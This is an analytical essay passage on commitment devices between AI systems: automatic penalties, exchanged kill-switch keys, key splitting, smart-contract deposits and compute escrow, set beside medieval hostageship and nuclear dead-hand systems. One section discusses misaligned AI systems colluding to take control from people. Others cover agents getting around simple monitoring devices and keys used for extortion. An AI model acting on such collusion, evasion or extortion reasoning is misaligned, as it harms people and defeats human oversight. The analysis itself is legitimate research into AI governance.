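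But these difficulties may be temporary. Leskelä suggests that very capable systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, so that others would trade with them more readily. If so, early systems would be poor at making commitments, but later ones would be much better at it. Even then, an inspector would have to examine each system's surroundings as well as the system itself.

Her first alternative is an arbitrator, a much more capable system that the parties build together to check whether each means to keep its promises. Because they would all watch its construction, no single party could easily bias it. It would not need to punish anyone, so agents that refused to submit to a central power might still accept it. But it would require a lot of resources, and it would have to keep growing as the systems it judged became more capable. Even a much more capable arbitrator might fail,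 since humans cannot predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of its much smaller brain. Systems could also rely on chains of trust. If A can verify B because they share components, and B knows C from past dealings, B can vouch for each to the other.

The second alternative, strategic delegation, addresses reluctance more directly. An owner appoints someone with different incentives to act for it. The chain store in Selten's game could appoint a manager whose pay depended on keeping rivals out. The manager would fight even in the twentieth town, and a rival who knew this might never open a shop. An AI holder could likewise give its key to a delegate whose only goal was to punish breaches. That would raise *q*, the chance that the holder decides to punish, and the delegate could still judge whether a breach had occurred.

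The giver, however, has to believe that the delegate has this goal and that the holder will not recall the delegate. If the delegate is as complex as its owner, its goals may be just as hard to discern. Leskelä suggests training a delegate openly for a single negotiation, but doubts that the negotiation could be kept separate from enforcement, which would again require a generally capable agent. A delegate eager to punish might also find breaches where there were none, as the ruthless medieval holder might.

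### Whether verification makes penalties unnecessary

AI systems that can verify each other's intentions can rely on promises, so they do not need automatic penalties. Systems that cannot verify intentions may also be unable to trust a penalty device, because its builder could have hidden a flaw in it.

The first half is too strong, because inspection shows only what a system intends at the time. Its developers may retrain it, or it may create a successor that does not feel bound by the promise. Inspection might also reveal that B keeps promises only while doing so benefits it. A would then know what to expect, but still could not rely on B until B put something at stake.

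A penalty that deters only some breaches can also make an agreement worthwhile when partial verification alone does not. Suppose A gains 5 if B keeps an agreement and loses 50 if B breaks it. If verification leaves A 88 percent confident that B will keep the agreement, A expects to lose 1.6 and should refuse. If a penalty would halve the remaining risk of a breach, A's confidence rises to 94 percent and it expects to gain 1.7.

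The second half leaves out that a device can be much simpler than the system that built it. A may be able to check a twenty-line program even if it cannot interpret the billions of learned numbers inside B. The parties can also build the device together. Leskelä accepts that a simple mechanism can be easy to understand from outside, although she thinks a clever agent may find ways around it. Automatic penalties could therefore be useful between systems that cannot interpret each other's inner workings but can both understand the device and what it acts on. How often AI systems would be in that position is unknown.

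Two recent experiments show what language models do once a binding device exists. Wyse and colleagues had pairs of identical models cross a small board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each player had only one of the two main colours, so they often needed each other's chips. They could make non-binding promises to supply chips for some of their partner's later moves. Across six models, players failed to hand over 32 percent of the promised chips when they fell due. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Some players may have failed only because they had run out of chips.

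The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract that software enforced by moving the promised chips automatically. A player who didn't have enough of the promised chips scored zero for the game. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79 percent of games with this contract, compared with 61 percent without a contract. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn, both finished in 46 percent. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the software-enforced ones, but players who had them made fewer additional trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract was enough.

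Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. They scaled the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | How it supports cooperation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | Nothing | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with detailed histories | Players see what new partners did before | 0.23 |
| Repeated play | Players can answer a defection in later rounds | 0.59 |
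| Mediator | Players may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 |
| Contract | Payments between players follow automatically from their actions | 0.80 |

In the repeated games, players had to punish defection themselves, and they scored lower than with contracts. But contracts can reward cooperation as well as penalise defection, so automatic punishment may not explain the whole difference. The gap also disappeared in a simulated population where better-scoring models replaced weaker ones, with repeated play, mediators and contracts all scoring at least 0.99. More capable systems may therefore not need automatic penalties if they expect to keep dealing with each other. But that expectation would not deter an agent that could destroy its partner by cheating once, because there would be no later rounds.

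In both experiments, the researchers' software enforced the contracts, and the models could not tamper with it. The software did the job of a court, which AI systems without a shared authority would lack. The results show that models can use a trustworthy enforcement device to cooperate, but not that they could build one themselves.

### Whether AI systems would ally against people

The same question affects how far people could rely on misaligned systems to keep each other in check. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement argues that two superintelligent systems could make reliable deals because each could understand the other's mind. People could not take part because they could not tell whether a system would keep its word once it no longer needed them. On this view, systems with quite different goals could agree to take control from people and divide the gains without liking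 each other, as rival colonial powers did when they divided up other people's land.

Sceptics reply that AI systems plotting against people would have reason to distrust each other, because each would know that the other was already lying to its developers and breaking promises to them. People, by contrast, have courts and long experience of enforcing contracts, and they could reward the first system to report the plot. That system might do better by accepting a modest payment from people than by trusting another conspirator to deliver a larger one.

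If AI systems can inspect each other, a broken promise to people is poor evidence that they would lie to each other. The supplement compares such a system to a used-car salesman who cheats most customers but is honest with mechanics, who can inspect the car. The sceptics have a stronger case if the systems cannot inspect each other. But the conspirators might then look for guarantees that do not depend on trust, such as an arrangement that leaves each of them able to shut down the others after they have taken control.

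## What self-execution removes from a threat, and what it leaves

One way to deal with a hostage holder that is reluctant to punish is to make the penalty automatic. People tried this long before computers, mostly by writing contracts or laws under which the breach itself triggered the penalty. Few of these penalties were fully automatic, because somebody still had to notice the breach or carry out the punishment.

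### Degrees of automation

A penalty has three steps: detecting the act, deciding on the response and carrying it out. A designer can automate one step and leave the others to people. An alarm bell at the ford would automate only detection, and King John would still have to decide what to do. A standing rule fixes the decision in advance: a certain act brings a certain penalty, and nobody is supposed to waive it. People still have to notice the act and impose the penalty, and they may fail to impose it. A fully automatic device, such as the charge under Llywelyn's treasury, performs all three steps without people.

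Henry de Neville's charter was a weak standing rule because the king who would have had to enforce it could also forgive him. Other medieval penalties left more of the enforcement to people other than the injured party.

### Penalties that nearly ran themselves

In late medieval Bohemia and Poland, guarantors promised to confine themselves if a debtor did not pay, a custom called obstagium. After a default, the creditor summoned the debtor or his guarantors by letter or messenger to an agreed town, where they had to stay in an inn or a burgher's house at their own expense until the debtor met his obligation (Čermák, 2021, *The Issues of Hostageship in Late Medieval Bohemia and Poland*). In a contract of 1426, two guarantors of the nobleman Oldřich of Rožmberk promised a burgher named Pavel that they would come to Krumlov, each with a servant and two horses, and lodge wherever Pavel told them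 to.

Once the guarantors had moved in, the penalty grew by itself, because food and fodder cost money every day. The guarantors could claim these expenses from the debtor, so his debt kept rising. Under some contracts, two more guarantors joined the first two after fourteen days, and as many as six pairs could end up in the same inn, so a growing number of angry friends wanted him to pay. One stay in Moravia, in 1580, lasted 512 days. The creditor did not have to feed or hurt anyone, and he could still get his money at the end, so he had little reason to hold back.

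But the creditor had to send the summons, and the guarantors had to obey it. Some took weeks or months to arrive, and a year's delay was apparently possible. Noblemen could send a squire in their place. If nobody came and the courts were not sitting, the creditor could nail a letter to the pillory calling the defaulter a liar and adding customary insults. This worked only on people who cared about their honour. Bohemia abolished obstagium at the end of the sixteenth century, which Čermák attributes to its inefficiency and to constant disputes, including some over false guarantors who ran up bills and did not pay.

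The medieval Church went further by making excommunication automatic for some offences, although a judge imposed it in most cases. The best-known rule, from the Second Lateran Council of 1139, covered anyone who violently attacked a member of the clergy, and ordinarily only the pope could lift the penalty. A believer who struck a priest without witnesses still knew what he had done and knew that he was already cut off from the sacraments, so he could not hope to escape the penalty by going undetected.

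An excommunicated man's neighbours were supposed to shun him, but they could do so only if they knew about the penalty. In 1418 Pope Martin V relieved the faithful of the duty to avoid most excommunicated people until a judge had publicly named them, so the social penalty again depended on somebody's decision. The spiritual penalty stayed automatic, but it deterred only those who believed in it, just as the threat of automatic shutdown deters only an AI system that cares whether it is shut down.

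### Perimeter and the doomsday machine

The closest any government is known to have come to a large-scale automatic penalty is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

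Leskelä writes that sensor input alone could trigger Soviet systems of this kind, which would make them fully automatic. She mentions this only in passing and cites Wikipedia, while Schwartz and Horowitz's more detailed account has an officer making the final decision. If they are right, Perimeter automated the detection and the selection of who would decide, but left the decision itself to a person. It also addressed a different problem from John's. Leaders killed in a first strike cannot retaliate, however willing they were, and Perimeter's main purpose was to ensure that someone could. It may also have made retaliation more likely because an officer who believes his country has already been destroyed has less to lose than a head of state who hopes to save it, though the officer could still refuse.

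In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn had imagined a machine that needed no officer to set it off. It was buried deep underground and could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors all over the United States would trigger it if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The machine had most of the qualities Kahn thought a deterrent should have, such as being frightening, cheap and hard to evade. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

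| Penalty | Detecting | Deciding | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstagium | The creditor | The contract sets the penalty, but the creditor chooses whether to invoke it | The guarantors, by going to the inn |
| Automatic excommunication | The offender's conscience; for others, a witness or judge | Church law, in advance | Immediate for a believer; shunning is up to the neighbours |
| Perimeter | Sensors and a dead communications link | An officer in a bunker | Missile forces |
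| Kahn's doomsday machine | Sensors | Nobody, once someone has armed it | The machine |

### Why a threat without a decider is believed

The strongest argument for automation comes from Schelling, who treated the ability to bind oneself as a source of bargaining power. The earlier holder could not deter a breach because it would lose 3 by killing the hostage. If it hands the job to a device it cannot stop, the giver compares a gain of 10 from breaching with a loss of 50 and keeps his promise. The penalty is never carried out, so the holder never loses the 3.

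The holder still makes a decision, but it does so when it arms the device. At that point it wants the giver to believe the threat, and arming the device achieves this. After a breach the holder would prefer to relent, but it no longer has a choice. Renegotiation is also impossible, because nobody can accept a payment from the giver to save the hostage, whatever the amount.

If the device fires, the holder still loses the ransom and makes an enemy of the giver's family, but those losses no longer affect whether the penalty is carried out. Automation therefore adds most to a threat's credibility when the holder would lose most by carrying it out, which is also when a mistake would harm the holder most. Nuclear threats are the extreme case. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that using nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate in kind would be irrational, so a leader who threatens it is hard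 to believe. A computer can carry out the threat anyway, because nobody has to program it to take the consequences into account.

States have other ways to make such threats more believable. They can give junior officers the authority to launch, keep missiles ready for immediate launch, or make the threat in public so that backing down would be embarrassing. But unless something malfunctions, a person still has to choose to launch. Schelling proposed a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. Even a small risk can deter. If the giver would gain 10 from a breach and lose 1,000 from the penalty, any chance of the penalty above 1 percent is enough. A holder might more easily persuade the giver that it has lost a little control than that it would knowingly destroy them both.

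### The other side has to know

A device that the giver has not heard of cannot influence what he does. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine and plans to announce it a few days later, but an American bomber sets it off first. The real Soviet Union also told outsiders little about its system, Perimeter, which Leskelä calls an "inexplicable policy decision." The secrecy is less puzzling if the aim was only to guarantee retaliation after the leaders had died, which Perimeter could do without the Americans knowing about it. But the secrecy would also have made Perimeter less of a deterrent to an American attack.

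The giver also has to believe that the device exists and is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, expect states to find this very hard to prove to each other. A government would be unlikely to show its enemies the source code, because they might find a weakness in it. Its enemies would also know that leaders dislike giving up control and could claim to have such a system without taking the risk of building one. A state could hold a demonstration or stake its reputation on a public announcement, and its rivals might learn the truth from spies or intercepted messages. A state once caught bluffing would find it harder to convince others the next time.

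Even a doubtful claim can deter, however. The giver expects the earlier holder to punish only one detected breach in ten, which leaves *p* at about 8.6 percent when deterrence requires more than 20. Suppose the holder now announces a device that detects and punishes breaches as well as the holder can, and the giver thinks there is one chance in four that the announcement is true. If it is false, the holder can still choose whether to punish. The chance that a detected breach leads to an attempt to punish rises from 10 percent to 32.5 percent, which raises *p* to about 28 percent, enough to deter. But holders with no device can do the same calculation, so the more a bare claim deters, the more of them will make it falsely, and the less a sensible giver will believe any such claim.

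Leskelä points out that verifying a commitment usually takes some cooperation from the other side, and the target of a threat has little reason to help make the threat more convincing. A giver that wants an agreement, by contrast, has a reason to inspect the device, because the holder may not sign without an inspection and the giver needs to know that it will be safe if it keeps its promise. But a giver that learns enough about the device to trust it may also learn how to disable it.

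### Asking people about automated threats

No state is known to have used a fully automatic nuclear threat in a crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the answers. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia. Putin has threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

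The researchers then varied who would carry out the threat. In the non-automated version of the first study, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, Russian AI systems would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected the NATO attack, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the launch system was switched on.

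The first study, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the British public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. It left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In the third, in October 2024, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order, with the second study's wording.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
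|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points (*p*-value below 0.001) | Up | No significant difference; about 39 percent either way |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down (*p*-value below 0.05) | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points (*p*-value about 0.02) |
| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

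Each *p*-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if automation had no effect. These values are unrelated to the *p* in the earlier formulas.

Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In the first study, automating the threat raised the share of respondents who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9 to 20 percent, and people also found the threat more believable, as the theory predicts. Automation also made the MPs more willing to give way, but they didn't think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it, and that some of them therefore chose the safer course. They also suggest that MPs who backed down could more easily defend their decision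 to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results. If either is right, automation influenced the MPs for a reason other than the one Schelling's argument depends on.

Automation also had less effect than one might expect from the argument. Even in the first study, 42 to 47 percent of respondents still supported using missiles or aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz describe changes of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest".

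The answers about accidents matter more for agreements than for nuclear crises. A giver's incentive to keep a promise depends on *p* − *f*, where *f* is the chance that the penalty falls although the giver has done nothing wrong. In the first study, automation raised respondents' estimate of the chance of a launch after a crossing by 12.3 points, and of a mistaken launch without one by more than 13, so on those figures it did not widen the gap. Respondents found the threat more believable, but they also thought it more likely that a launch would happen even if the threat was obeyed. The comparison is rough, because the survey did not measure the gap directly and respondents may have had different periods in mind for the two questions.

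Schwartz and Horowitz raise the possibility that respondents became less willing to cross the line because they feared an accident. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia switches the machine off. In a lasting agreement, the machine would stay on for as long as both sides kept their promises, so the giver could not escape the risk of an accident by behaving well and might therefore prefer to have no agreement.

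### From nuclear threats to AI agreements

The experiments offer limited guidance on agreements between AI systems, most obviously because all the respondents were people. Language models may react to nuclear threats quite differently. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that when Kenneth Payne, a professor of defence studies, put three models through simulated nuclear crises, they threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios. That result does not show whether models would give way to a threat, or whether it would matter to them that a machine was behind it.

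The scenario also involves extortion. Britain never agreed to Putin's device and would get nothing in return for respecting it, whereas an AI system that accepted a penalty as part of a bargain would get the other side's promise. The AI system might therefore resent the device less, and it could refuse the bargain if the device seemed likely to misfire. Most importantly, the story told respondents that the system existed, which is what two AI systems would find hardest to verify. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that at least some people who accept that a machine has replaced a human decider find the threat more believable or harder to defy. Whether AI systems would respond the same way is an open question, although one that reasons backwards from the holder's last decision ought to respond more strongly than the MPs did.

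### What a simple device can check

A simple automatic device is the easiest kind for a giver to trust, but it can test only simple conditions. Leskelä thinks that such mechanisms suit destructive threats well but that most contracts worth making would be too complicated for them. Suppose systems A and B, from the earlier example of the shared factory output, install a device that counts the crates arriving at A's warehouse and destroys something of B's if fewer than a hundred arrive in a month. It cannot detect whether the crates contain what B promised, or whether a shortfall was B's fault or the result of a flood. Software could easily enforce the promises in Wyse and colleagues' trading game because each one concerned a known number of coloured chips.

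The parties could add a sensor for quality, another for the weather, and a rule for each excuse. Each addition brings the device closer to the agreement they want but makes it harder to inspect. If they install an AI system to judge whether B has broken the agreement, they must again trust a complicated mind. Automatic punishment therefore suits a dispute over a single, easily measured act, such as an attack across a border, better than a long partnership in which the parties' duties keep changing.

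Leskelä's other objection is that even when a device works perfectly, the agent facing it can still act on everything around it. B could fill the crates with bricks, or build a second factory that the agreement does not mention and send the good output there. Llywelyn could have marched his hundred men over a different ford. The device would detect no violation, and it might even help the cheat, because A would be watching the counter instead of B. To write a good trigger, A must predict what B might try, which Leskelä expects to be especially hard among AI systems that differ from each other more than people or countries do. If B is much more capable than A, B may be able to get around most of the conditions that are simple enough for A to check.

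Automatic devices are still useful despite these objections, because bricks and second factories take resources, and a trick that takes more than the breach would bring is not worth trying. But an estimate of the chance of detection that is accurate for honest accidents and clumsy cheats may be far too high for a capable agent that has had months to study the sensor. Automation raises *q*, the chance of a decision to punish, to 1, but it may lower *d*, the chance of detection, because an automatic device, unlike a holder who is free to use its judgment, cannot respond to things that nobody thought of when the agreement was made.

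### Who chose the trigger and who can switch it off

With an automatic device, somebody also has to decide what counts as a breach before knowing the circumstances. Kahn's machine would have responded to five bombs. An enemy who knew this might have concluded that it could drop four, a risk it would be less likely to take against a president who had never named a number. A device with a published threshold doesn't deter anything below it.

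Someone still has to switch the device on, and a holder that would hesitate to punish may also hesitate to arm it. The United States, China, Britain and France have all made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, although an automatic system could make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think the danger of escalation and the loss of personal control would put leaders off such systems. If a holder arms its device only when relations turn bad, the giver can break the agreement while the device is still off. Two parties could avoid this by arming it together when they sign, when both most want the agreement to hold.

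Automation does not make a threat more credible if the holder can still stop the penalty after the trigger has fired. The holder will relent or cancel the penalty in return for something, just as it would have without the device, and the giver foresees this. A penalty that nobody can stop remains credible, but the risk of it firing by mistake gives the holder a good reason never to switch the device on.

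## Exchanged keys, escrow and automatic triggers between AI systems

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for AI systems that hold each other's kill-switch keys, so the designs here combine parts that were mostly made for other purposes. Engineers have proposed locks on AI chips that would let governments enforce rules. Cryptographers have written programs that hold deposits and confiscate them. Two policy researchers have described a penalty that would fall automatically on the United States if it attacked first.

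| Design | Who detects a breach | Who decides to punish | Who carries it out | Whom the parts were meant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged keys | The other AI system | The other AI system | Locks on the chips | Governments licensing chips |
| A key split among custodians | The custodians | A quorum of custodians | The same custodians, together | Authorities guarding a licensing key |
| Deposits in a program | The program, from digital records | Nobody | The program | Traders and software agents |
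| Computers housed with a third party | The host | The host | The host | States |
| Automatic trigger | Sensors | Nobody, once the device is armed | A lock or power switch | The United States |

### Exchanged keys

In the simplest design, systems A and B exchange keys that let each stop the other. Researchers have mostly studied such keys as licences for chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it stops or slows down until its operator obtains a new licence.

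The lock can be built into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each of which checks the licence independently. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 1 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, although each block is exposed on the chip's surface.

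The proposals give the key to a public authority. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a central body would approve or refuse new licences according to current risks, which would let governments pause AI development. If two AI systems, A and B, exchanged keys instead, each would license the other's chips. A would watch for breaches by B and decide whether to punish them, with the same discretion King John had over his hostages. B's chips would carry out the penalty as soon as A sent a message or, if the licences were the kind that expire, stopped renewing them.

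A would have less to fear than John did, however. After the hangings at Nottingham, Llywelyn could still fight back, but using a kill-switch key harms B itself. If the key works, B cannot retaliate or tell anyone what A did, and A can take its factory and computers. Without the fear of retaliation that restrained medieval hostage holders, A might be too willing to use the key, even if B has kept every promise.

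Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 60 to each system. A system that uses its key first takes everything, worth 100, and the other gets 0. If both use their keys at once, chance decides which message arrives first, so each gets 50 on average. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

| | B keeps the agreement | B fires |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A fires | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

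If B keeps the agreement, A gets 100 by firing and 60 by holding back. If B fires, A gets 50 by firing and nothing by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both fire. The keys, meant to protect the agreement, give each system a new way to break it that yields 40 more than keeping it if the other holds back. The prospect of future dealings cannot deter either system from firing, because firing ends those dealings.

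If only A held a key, it could also profit without firing, by demanding payment for leaving B running. Firing would bring A 40 more than the agreement does, and B would give up as much as 60 to survive, so both would prefer any payment between 40 and 60 to a shutdown. Earlier, the giver could refuse a second payment because the holder would lose 3 by killing the hostage. B has no such protection, and paying wouldn't make it safe because A would still have the key. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that AI systems able to bind themselves could use that ability for extortion.

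These results depend heavily on A getting 100 from destroying B. If only B knows how to run the factory, A might get just 30, and would then prefer to keep B as a working partner. Exchanged keys are therefore safest when the systems need each other's continuing work and most dangerous when they mainly want each other's property.

States could end up in a similar position without exchanging anything. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them. They worry that it stays stable only while each country can see into the other's projects and sabotage them, and they rate its risk of war as high. A sabotaged state would still have its army, so striking first should be less tempting than it would be for A.

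### An automatic return penalty

B can protect itself with a device that shuts A down whenever A shuts B down. The device has to run on machines that A's key cannot shut down. It could monitor a regular signal from B and shut A down when the signal stops. The Soviet system Perimeter had a similar purpose.

Let *r* be the chance that the return penalty works. Firing first is now worth 100 × (1 − *r*) to A on average. Once *r* exceeds 40 percent, that is less than the 60 that A gets by keeping the agreement, so a fairly unreliable device is enough to deter a system that trusts its partner to hold back.

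A suspicious system is harder to deter. Let *x* be A's estimate of the chance that B is about to fire. If A holds back, its expected payoff is 60 × (1 − *x*), because it gets nothing if B fires. If A fires, its expected payoff is 100 × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *x*/2), because it loses half the races in which B is firing too. With a return penalty that works half the time, A fires once it thinks B is more than 29 percent likely to fire. With one that works 90 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 91 percent. Each side may attack only because it expects the other to, a danger Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

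A return penalty that always works would remove the fear, because firing would then be worth nothing to A. But it would also punish A for using its key after a real breach. Suppose B keeps all the factory's output and leaves A with 20. If firing means certain shutdown, A will put up with the 20, and B knows it, so the reluctance problem returns.

In this example, for A to punish a breach and otherwise hold back, firing must be worth more than 20 and less than 60, so the return penalty has to work between 40 and 80 percent of the time. At 70 percent, firing is worth 30, and A would fire after a breach but otherwise only if it thought B was more than 67 percent likely to fire. A device that sometimes fails therefore does better here than a perfect one. In practice, the two systems are unlikely to know each other's payoffs, or the device's failure rate, well enough to aim for this range. They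 could instead have the device respond only to unprovoked attacks, but then it would have to determine who had broken the agreement.

### Who hands over the key first

The exchange itself is also risky for A and B, because if A sends its key first, B can shut A down instead of replying. In 1999 the computer scientists Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved that, without a trusted third party, no procedure can guarantee two parties a fair exchange, in which both get what they were promised or neither gets anything. The intuition is another backward argument. Whoever sends the last message has already received everything it will get, so it can withhold that message. If the exchange would be fair even without the last message, that message was unnecessary, and the same problem applies to the one before it.

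The parties can reduce the risk by releasing their keys one binary digit at a time. If B stops early, it is at most one digit ahead, and both sides have to find the missing digits by trial and error. This is reasonably fair if both systems are equally fast, but not if one is much faster. With 40 digits missing, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A system that tests a billion a second needs at most 18 minutes, and one a thousand times slower needs up to 13 days. The faster system would have plenty of time to shut the slower one down before it found its missing digits.

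A and B could also exchange the keys to a few chips at a time, so that neither has much to gain by stopping. Otherwise they need a third party. It can collect both keys before releasing either, and in a version of this exchange that cryptographers developed in the 1990s, it acts only if one side complains. But if A and B both trust a third party with the keys, they may prefer to leave the keys with it.

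### Splitting a key among custodians

In an escrow, a third party or a program holds assets or keys and releases or forfeits them under agreed conditions. Giving B's key to one custodian would only replace A with another holder, so the parties might require several custodians to act together. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends such a quorum for the keys that generate chip licences, because a thief who stole one custodian's key could not issue licences with it alone.

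In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several custodians. Suppose B's key is the number 7. B picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives the first custodian the point (1, 10), the second (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One custodian cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If B wants to require three custodians to agree, it uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that too few points reveal nothing about the key.

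Whoever combines the shares of a key learns the whole key and could use it again. With a multisignature, which *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives as an example of a quorum, each custodian signs the order with a separate key. The chip carries out the order only if it has enough signatures, so nobody ever holds a key that works alone.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest a related arrangement for states that inspect each other's data centres. The data centre would encrypt its output with both states' keys, so that neither could read it without the other's consent. A variant gives additional keys to neutral parties. Requiring both sides' consent makes sense for protecting secrets, but it would make a penalty unenforceable. B would never agree to its own shutdown, so a quorum for punishing B has to be able to act without B's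 consent.

The custodians' discretion matters as much as A's did. The giver in the earlier example keeps its promise if the holder punishes at least 24 of every 100 detected breaches, so a single custodian who would punish 30 in 100 is enough. But if five such custodians hold the key, three must agree to punish, and each decides independently, they would punish only about 16 in 100, and the giver would break the agreement. If each custodian would punish 60 in 100, the five together would punish about 68.

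The same rule greatly reduces abuse. If each custodian has a 10 percent chance of wanting to fire without a breach, the chance that at least three do is below 1 percent. Splitting a key therefore works well against a holder who is too eager to fire, but it can make reluctance worse. These figures also assume that nobody bribes the custodians. Either side needs to bribe only three of the five, A to have B shut down or B to get away with a breach.

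### Deposits that a program forfeits

A program can make the decision instead of the custodians. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments among the devices that could help AI agents keep commitments, and suggests connecting agents to services people already use or building new ones for agents. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) suggest smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

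Suppose B promises to send A a certain file by Friday. A and B each deposit 50 in a smart contract. If only one of them has paid by Monday, the contract refunds that deposit. Once both have paid, neither can withdraw, and the contract settles the deposits without anyone having to make a decision. B then uploads the file, and the contract compares it with a digital fingerprint that A and B recorded in advance. If they match, the contract returns both deposits. If Friday passes without a match, B loses its 50.

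Because of the refund, neither party takes a risk by going first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses this kind of conditional commitment among American states that have promised to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same.

The parties must also decide where a forfeited deposit goes. If A gets it, A has a reason to obstruct the upload, like the seller in Friedman's rice sale. The program can instead destroy the money by sending it to an account that nobody can open, so the deposit is as useless to A as the buyer's son was to the seller.

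A program of this kind can use only information that reaches it in digital form. It can check a file, but someone has to report that a hundred crates have arrived at A's warehouse. Whoever makes that report can lie, take a bribe or be lenient, so the agreement again depends on someone's discretion. Sun and colleagues observe that a commitment can be perfectly credible even when the information that goes into it is false.

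The operators of the computers that maintain the ledger can also exploit their position. The operator who assembles the next batch of transactions sees them before they take effect and can insert its own just before or after them. Sun and colleagues report that operators do this for profit. The researchers also expect AI agents to try flooding the network to block other agents' messages. A could do this to keep B's file off the ledger until Saturday.

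If B's promise concerns its own behaviour, such as running only a particular model, A needs evidence of what B computed. Sun and colleagues describe two approaches. B can attach a cryptographic proof that it ran the right program, but in 2023 this made even small models like GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Alternatively, others can watch B and take its deposit if they catch it cheating. Most working systems, including those with staking penalties, use the second approach because it takes far less computation. It fails when one successful cheat brings in much more than the deposit. Sun and colleagues cite losses of $20 million from an attack that exploited such an imbalance.

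### Housing computers with someone else

The fullest account of a large stake in escrow concerns a state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, since a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. They call their strongest mechanisms speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today.

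They argue that the United States could not prove its good intentions simply by spending a lot of money, because an aggressive government would have even more to gain from avoiding an early war and would spend as much. The loss has to depend on what the government does later. In their model, an aggressive government gains *V* but loses a stake *m* if it turns on its rivals. It holds back if *m* is at least as large as *V*, and the rivals then have no reason to attack, whatever they think of its intentions. This is the familiar condition for deterrence when punishment is certain.

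In an escrow, the United States would give resources to a third party and get them back only if it kept its commitment. But if the return date is fixed, an aggressive government can wait until the day after to break its commitment. Patell and Guest suggest a stake that the owner never needs back. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. Unlike Gruffydd, who was of no use to Llywelyn while in John's custody, the chips would keep working for their owner. Alternatively, the host could return the stake a long time after the United States reached some milestone in AI, which would give rivals a limited period to catch up or negotiate.

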